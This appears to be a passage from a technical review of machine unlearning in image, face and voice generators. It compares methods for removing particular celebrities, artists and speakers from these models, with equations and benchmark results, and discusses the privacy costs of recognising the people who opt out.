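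$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M} B^{T}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

This shrinks the parts of $t$ that are strong in the reference concepts. The number $\gamma$ controls how strongly it does so.

Suppose a value has two entries, one for faces in general and one for what is specific to Bruce Lee. His vector is $t = (0.8, 0.6)$, and all the reference values are $(1, 0)$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the matrix in brackets has 1.2 and 0.2 on its diagonal, so $d = (0.67, 3)$, which points mostly towards what is specific to him. With the gate fully open, AdaVD would change another person's value from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.36, -0.48)$ and destroy most of the general face. CARE would change it only to $(0.95, -0.21)$. CARE would change Bruce Lee's value to $(0.64, -0.14)$, which keeps most of the general face but loses the part that identifies him.

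In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing Bruce Lee with MACE changed pictures of Tom Cruise by 71.20 on the FID scale. AdaVD changed them by 13.11 and CARE by 5.89, and CARE also removed Bruce Lee more thoroughly than AdaVD did. The researchers took the figures for earlier methods from previous work, but their own smaller comparison gave a similar result, with 11.72 for AdaVD and 6.53 for CARE.

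When the references were too similar to Bruce Lee, CARE protected part of what it was supposed to remove, and his CLIP score after removal was 22.9 instead of 17.2. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.1 or less protected so much that he was hardly removed.

Upman and colleagues checked other celebrities but did not test whether the model could still draw an ordinary person. Tu and colleagues had found that this ability declines as erasures accumulate. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests neighbours, wider categories and everyday pictures separately. Its method trains adapters and penalises the share of each change that lies outside the directions associated with the target. If a change is $(3, 4)$ and only the first direction belongs to the target, the penalty is $4/5$.

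After GRACE removed 50 celebrities, a detector still recognised other celebrities in 83.0 percent of their pictures, compared with 90.1 percent before. But FID relative to the unedited model had reached 32.1, so the model's output had changed much more than the recognition rates suggest. GRACE tested the effect on wider categories only for cartoon characters, for example by checking whether a model without Snoopy could still draw dogs. It did not test whether a model without the 50 celebrities could still draw an ordinary person.

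### Why artists are harder to remove than celebrities

CARE's results allow a comparison of faces and styles with the same method and model. The last two columns give the average disturbance to four other celebrities or artists:

| Removed | CLIP score before | CLIP score after CARE | Others disturbed by AdaVD | Others disturbed by CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 18.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
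| Marilyn Monroe | 27.7 | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8 | 21.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Van Gogh | 29.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Picasso | 29.1 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Monet | 29.0 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

CARE disturbed the other celebrities and the other artists about equally, but the match with the removed target fell by an average of 10.1 points for celebrities and only 4.0 for artists. CLIP may score a missing face and a missing style differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction agrees with Moon and colleagues' results.

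*SAEmnesia* makes a seemingly opposite claim, that styles are generally easier to erase than objects. It relies on UnlearnCanvas, where the photo editor applied each style uniformly and made the styles easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues' classifier recognised 98 percent of those styles in generated pictures. Real artists' styles overlap much more. When Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on real paintings, it recognised only 56.7 percent of the styles in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0.

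Faces overlap too, but in a way that helps the editor. Almost all faces have the same basic structure, and models are trained on many examples of it, so a method can estimate what faces have in common and protect it. This lets the model draw other people's faces after the edit. Some people are still harder to separate than others. When CARE removed Melania Trump, pictures of Anne Hathaway changed slightly more than with AdaVD, which the researchers attribute to features that Trump shares with the people to be kept.

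Painters in an art movement share some of the features that make each of them recognisable. Loose brushwork and scenes of modern life, for example, are part of both Degas's and Cassatt's styles. If an edit meant to remove Degas protects everything the Impressionists have in common, much of his style remains, but removing those features also makes the model worse at reproducing Cassatt's. An artist who works outside any movement should be easier to remove cleanly, but none of these studies tests this directly.

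### Whether the technique survives without the name

These benchmarks prompt the model for an erased style by name and count it as a failure if the style appears. They then test whether the model can still draw dogs, imitate other artists or produce realistic everyday scenes. None of them prompts for thick, swirling brushstrokes without naming Van Gogh and compares the result with the unedited model's output for the same prompt. A method could therefore score perfectly even if it left the model unable to produce his technique from a description.

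Zhang and colleagues' test with combinations comes fairly close, since it checks that a style survives on other subjects, but its prompts still name the style. The recovery tests on image models are also indirect evidence, because a style that returns through an unusual input was never fully removed. Researchers count this as a failure, but it would be a partial success for someone who wants to remove the name and keep the technique. Ordinary users could hardly benefit, though, if only an optimised input can reach the technique.

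A direct test would be to prompt the edited and unedited models with a description of the brushwork in plain words, then have judges compare the pictures for technical quality. The judges would also say whose style they saw. If the edited model's pictures were rated as highly for technique but fewer judges named Van Gogh, the edit would have removed the person and kept the skill.

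## Removing one person from a model that can copy anyone

Voice cloners copy whoever speaks on the user's recording, including people who were not in the training data, and Arc2Face does much the same with faces. Removing a person from such a model means making it fail to copy that person while it still copies everyone else as before.

### Why deleting the recordings changes little

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to stop VoiceBox, a voice cloner, from copying particular people. They trained it on about 50,000 hours of English speech by some 7,000 people, then picked ten of these speakers to remove, with an average of 20 minutes of speech each. A speaker-recognition network scored how closely the model's output resembled the recording it was supposed to copy. Two real recordings of the same person score 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people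 score 0.09.

The original model scored 0.708 for the ten speakers. The researchers also trained a model from scratch without speech from the ten speakers, which is the usual standard for successful unlearning. It scored 0.687, so it still copied them about as closely as one real recording of a person resembles another. Retraining made little difference because the user's recording supplies the missing information.

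### Training a voice cloner to make exceptions

VoiceBox can also read a text without a recording to copy. The voice then depends on the random noise from which the model starts, so it varies from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues' method, teacher-guided unlearning, makes use of this. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads a text $y$ without a recording. The copy in training receives the same text together with a recording $x^f$ of a speaker to forget, and learns to produce what the teacher produced. With $\theta$ for the original model and $\theta^-$ for the edited one, the aim is

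$$\theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \theta(y)$$

For recordings of all other speakers, the ordinary training continues. The total loss is $0.2\,L_{\text{remain}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{forget}}$.

A single replacement voice would be simpler, but it could reveal the speaker's identity. If the model learned to lower a forgotten speaker's pitch by a fixed amount, the result would sound like someone else, but anyone who knew the rule could raise the pitch again and recover the original voice. A voice that changes every time leaves no fixed rule to reverse.

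The table compares this method with three others. Sample-guided unlearning is a simpler method by the same team that uses real recordings of other speakers as targets. The divergence method trains the model to differ as much as possible from the original on the forgotten speakers:

| Method | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
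| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Low similarity to a forgotten speaker is weak evidence on its own that a method worked. The divergence method scored well on similarity because the model had learned to produce noise when given forgotten speakers' recordings, and nearly half the words were wrong. Teacher-guided unlearning kept the speech clear and lowered the similarity to the range typical of two different people. Twenty-five listeners agreed, rating the output's similarity to forgotten speakers at 1.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, down from 4.44 for the original model. They rated its similarity to other speakers at 4.67, slightly above the original model's 4.47.

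The evidence that the replacement voices are random is weaker. Kim and colleagues devised a randomness score with a maximum of 1, and it rose only from 0.846 for a model that copies the speakers faithfully to 0.871 for the one that replaces their voices. The score therefore doesn't distinguish copying from random replacement very sharply.

The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, reducing the similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. Training the edited model again on about 15 minutes of speech from each forgotten speaker brought their voices back, with a score of 0.735, but the score for everyone else fell to 0.303. Kim and colleagues argue that this amounts to building a new model for those ten speakers rather than restoring the old one. That distinction does little to protect a forgotten speaker, since someone who wants to imitate her doesn't need the model to copy anyone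 else. However, retraining with only a minute of speech from each speaker did not bring their voices back.

### Suppressing a voice at run time

Teacher-guided unlearning took 145,000 training steps in the main experiment, compared with 500,000 to train VoiceBox originally, and each new request to remove a voice requires more training. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents TruS, a method that needs no training. A service using TruS keeps a list of voice embeddings for people who have opted out, and changes the model's activations only when someone requests one of those voices.

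TruS first averages the model's activations over recordings of 30 other speakers, separately for each layer and each step of generation. When a request involves someone on the list, it subtracts this average from that person's activations $X$ and scales the difference to length one, which gives a direction $S$. It then removes the part of the activations that lies along $S$:

$$X' = X - \alpha\,(X \cdot S)\,S$$

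The researchers set the strength $\alpha$ to 1.2. Suppose the other speakers' activations average $(1, 2)$ and the person's are $(4, 6)$. The direction from the average to the person is $(0.6, 0.8)$, along which the person measures 7.2 and the average speaker 2.2. TruS subtracts $1.2 \times 7.2 = 8.64$, which leaves $-1.44$. Counterfactual Feature Steering, the similar method for celebrities in an image model, would have stopped at the average speaker's 2.2. Because TruS goes past that value, it limits the damage by changing mainly the layers, and the steps within them, where the person differs most from the average.

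Lee and colleagues tested TruS on F5-TTS, a different voice cloner. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people in its training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people outside it. For the second group, the share of wrong words rose from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. The suppression is only partial. If Kim and colleagues' scale applies, 0.488 is still much closer to the similarity between recordings of one person (0.66) than to the similarity between recordings of two different people (0.09).

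Lee and colleagues also ran teacher-guided unlearning on F5-TTS, where it did far worse than on VoiceBox. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity was 0.510 for the forgotten speakers and 0.549 for the others. The success on VoiceBox may depend on the model or on details of the training. Lee and colleagues say that such methods can't handle people outside the training data, but Kim and colleagues' test with one such speaker suggests they can.

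In speech research, one of the TruS experiments has come closest to keeping a manner while removing the person. The researchers took ten speakers from a collection of emotional speech, generated 30 utterances for each, and measured how well the emotion in the output matched the emotion in the recording. TruS lowered the emotion score only slightly, from 0.732 to 0.723, while similarity to the speaker fell from 0.217 to 0.131.

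This result is promising, but F5-TTS had barely copied these voices, so there was little likeness to remove. A better test would use emotional recordings that the model copies well. Emotional ways of speaking are also shared by everyone, whereas a habitual drawl or an odd way of stressing words helps to identify one speaker. Because $S$ contains whatever distinguishes the person from the average, it could well include such habits.

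### Replacing a face from one photograph

Research on faces began with a similar task. *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced GUIDE, which removes a person from a face generator using one photograph, even if that person was not in the training data. The generator, EG3D, is a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image model that turns a code directly into a picture. A separate network converts the photograph into a code $w_u$, and GUIDE retrains the generator so that this code produces a different face.

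The obvious replacement is the average face, with code $\bar w$. But someone who already looks fairly average would hardly change, so GUIDE continues past the average to the opposite side:

$$w_t = \bar w - d\,\frac{w_u - \bar w}{\lVert w_u - \bar w \rVert}$$

If the average code is $(1, 2)$ and the person's code is $(4, 6)$, a distance $d$ of 5 gives the target $(-2, -2)$. A person whose code is $(1.3, 2.4)$ gets the same target, although her code is only half a unit from the average. Seo and colleagues also train the generator on codes close to the photograph's, because another picture of the same person has a slightly different code. A third part of the loss preserves faces further away.

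Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LEGATO*, compared GUIDE with their own method. LEGATO leaves the generator's weights alone and adds small adapters, which change the activations $h$ gradually over several steps:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \Delta t \cdot f(h_t, t)$$

The function $f$ is the part that is trained, and a penalty keeps it from changing abruptly between steps. The adapters have 1.5 million weights, whereas GUIDE retrains 28.2 million.

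The researchers compared faces made from the same code before and after removal, using a face-recognition network for which 1 means identical. They also measured FID between the two generators' pictures. These results are for celebrities outside the training data:

| Method | Photograph used for removal | Other photographs of the person | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.02 | 0.23 | 7.44 |
| Ordinary adapters | −0.01 | 0.16 | 7.08 |
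| LEGATO | 0.00 | 0.18 | 6.09 |

All three methods completely changed the face in the original photograph. They did less well on other photographs of the same person, so one picture doesn't fully define a face. Ordinary adapters removed people about as well as LEGATO, but LEGATO changed the rest of the output less. As with other add-ons, though, anyone who has the model can detach the adapters and restore its ability to copy the person.

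### Many people and successive requests

GUIDE removes one person at a time. In *SUGAR*, Nguyen and colleagues gave each removed person their own replacement face. They replaced GUIDE's fixed rule with a small network that chooses which direction to move from the average. The network learns to keep the generator's internal features similar while making the picture look like somebody else.

The second change protects other people. SUGAR estimates how much each weight $\theta_i$ matters for faces near the removed one, written $F_i$, and adds a penalty for changing it from its original value $\theta_i^*$:

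$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

A weight that matters ten times as much costs ten times as much to move, so training prefers to change weights that nearby faces hardly use. The table gives the similarity between faces before and after removal. The figures for people who were supposed to stay are for celebrities outside the training data:

| People removed | Removed, GUIDE | Removed, SUGAR | Kept, GUIDE | Kept, SUGAR |
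|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

GUIDE removed people more thoroughly, but after 50 removals it had changed almost everyone else's face too. SUGAR also got worse at preserving the people who were supposed to stay. Their score halved between one removal and 50, ending only 0.11 above the score for removed people. After 50 removals, FID for the kept celebrities was 137 with SUGAR and 175 with GUIDE.

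Human judgements favoured SUGAR more clearly. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 60 participants gave 579 responses in a test with 20 removed and 20 kept people. Participants recognised the kept people in 86 percent of cases with SUGAR and in 1.9 percent with GUIDE. With either method, between 80 and 100 percent of participants failed to match a removed person's original picture to the new one. To test removal requests that arrive one after another, the researchers ran four rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. In their sample pictures, damage to other faces built up over the rounds with GUIDE but mostly didn't with SUGAR.

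In Chen and colleagues' tests, GUIDE forgot too little. When they removed three people, its similarity score for the removed people rose to 0.28, while FID increased only from 7.44 to 8.12. Nguyen and colleagues found instead that GUIDE changed too much, perhaps partly because the two teams measured side effects differently. LEGATO scored $-0.02$ after three removals, but there are no results for it with dozens of people.

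Nguyen and colleagues object to a standard replacement face for the same reason Kim and colleagues object to a fixed voice. If removed people all turn into similar faces, an observer can tell that someone has asked to be removed. In a plot of the generator's internal codes, the faces GUIDE had replaced formed their own cluster, while the faces SUGAR had replaced were mixed in with everyone else's.

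### Moving a face to a chosen neighbour

PIU, the method by Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues for removing faces from Arc2Face, adapts ESD's training target. It starts from the noise prediction for another person, the anchor, instead of the prediction without a prompt. With $c_f$ for the face to forget and $c_a$ for the anchor, the training target is

$$\epsilon(c_a) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(c_f) - \epsilon(c_a)\big]$$

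With $\eta = 0$, the model would simply learn to draw the anchor. In a test on ten people, this setting lowered similarity to the original person only to 0.56, while $\eta = 1.5$ lowered it to 0.28.

As with objects, an anchor works best when it is similar to the target but not too similar. For faces, a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the person's embedding gave the best balance between removal and picture quality. That is roughly as similar as the closest picture of a different person in the researchers' collection of celebrity photographs, which typically scored about 0.25.

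Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues used PIU to remove 50 celebrities, each from a fresh copy of the model. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.31 for the removed person, but only from 0.75 to 0.72 for other people. WID, an earlier identity-removal method, lowered the score to 0.32 for removed people, but also to 0.44 for others. PIU only slightly reduced the pictures' suitability for face recognition, from 0.76 to 0.75.

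A second face-recognition network gave nearly the same similarity scores. This check was needed because Arc2Face takes its input from the first network, so PIU might have lowered that network's scores without changing the face much. In the celebrity photographs, a score of about 0.4 separated pairs of pictures of the same person from pairs of different people, so 0.31 counts as a different face. The experiment doesn't show what happens as more people are removed from the same model.

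### The system must recognise whom to leave out

All of these methods treat one person's recordings or photographs differently from everyone else's, so the system has to be able to tell which are hers. TruS uses an explicit list of embeddings for this. Teacher-guided unlearning, GUIDE and PIU train the distinction into the model, where it is harder to see. A model that responds with random voices to her recordings and copies everyone else must be detecting her in some way. Removing its ability to produce her voice on request has therefore given it the ability to single her out.

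Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, provide the best evidence of how much depends on this. They worked with a voice cloner called StyleTTS2 and tested two filters that replace a removed speaker's recording with someone else's before it reaches the model. The ordinary filter relies on a speaker-recognition network. The ideal filter receives the correct answer about who is speaking. A third method, encoder-guided poisoning, instead trains the model to respond to removed speakers with other people's voices. Each cell in the table gives the similarity for kept speakers, then for removed ones:

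| Method | 1 removed | 15 removed | 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Ordinary filter | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Ideal filter | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| Trained model | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.81 |

This recognition network gives high scores even to voices of different people, about 0.7 on average, so a score of 0.63 means the filter has replaced the voice. With perfect recognition, replacement works as well for 100 people as for one. The ordinary filter replaced nearly everyone's voice, even when only one person was on its list. It used the network's default threshold and accepted a match with any single recording, so a better-tuned filter should make fewer mistakes. The trained model separated the two groups fairly well for up to 15 people, but barely for 100.

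An added penalty for resembling removed speakers lowered the similarity for one speaker to 0.48, but it also made the speech less clear, raising word errors for that speaker from 3.0 to 7.9 percent. The penalty helped less when more speakers were removed, because making a voice less like one removed person can make it more like another.

With 100 people removed, the trained model's output had an average similarity of 0.94 to whichever other removed person it most resembled. The ideal filter also scored 0.94, so a score this high doesn't necessarily indicate a leak. This network evidently rates almost any voice as close to at least one person in a group of 100. That makes the measure a poor test of forgetting, and it also suggests why recognition gets harder as the list grows.

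Even a good recogniser runs into this problem. Suppose it mistakes one person for another only once in 1,000 comparisons, and that the errors are independent. With $n$ people on the list, the chance that it wrongly matches an outsider to at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

That is 1 percent for ten people, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but let more recordings of removed people through, especially if someone disguised them first. Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to recover a voice to future work.

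Recognition also creates a privacy problem, because a person who wants to be left out has to supply the biometric data she wants to keep out of the system. GUIDE needs one photograph and TruS one recording, while Kim and colleagues trained on about 15 minutes of speech per person. Someone who was never in the training data would be giving the company a sample of her voice for the first time. If the company keeps a list of embeddings, a leak would reveal both the voices and who had asked for protection.

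Training the exception into the weights avoids a separate list, but the exception can still be visible to users. Anyone who has a recording of the novelist can ask the model to copy it. If the model copies other people well but repeatedly produces a voice that isn't hers, she has probably been removed. Varying the substitute voice makes it harder to reconstruct hers, but it doesn't hide her removal. A plausible replacement face like SUGAR's is less conspicuous, though someone with her photograph could still notice that the model fails only on her.

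### People who never ask

Someone who never asks for removal remains as easy to copy as before. This includes people who don't know that such models exist and nearly everyone whose voice has been recorded. A service could instead copy only people who have given permission. It would still have to recognise them, but it would need to hold data only on people who had agreed, and its errors would more often be refusals than unwanted copies.

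Kim and colleagues warn that removing one speaker to protect her could also deny the technology to people with similar voices, which would matter to someone who relies on a synthetic version of their own voice. Their results are reassuring, because the edited model scored 0.622 on recordings that closely resembled a forgotten speaker's, compared with 0.637 for the original model. But they removed only ten speakers, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues' results for 100 are a reason not to extrapolate to larger numbers.

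The replacement can also be another real person. PIU takes its anchors from the same collection of celebrity photographs as the people it removes, so a request for a removed celebrity's face yields a picture that resembles another celebrity. Lertpetchpun and colleagues train their model to respond with the voices of speakers who weren't removed. Neither method requires the consent of the people used as replacements. Teacher-guided unlearning and SUGAR use generated voices and faces that aren't meant to match any real person, although a generated voice can still happen to sound like one.
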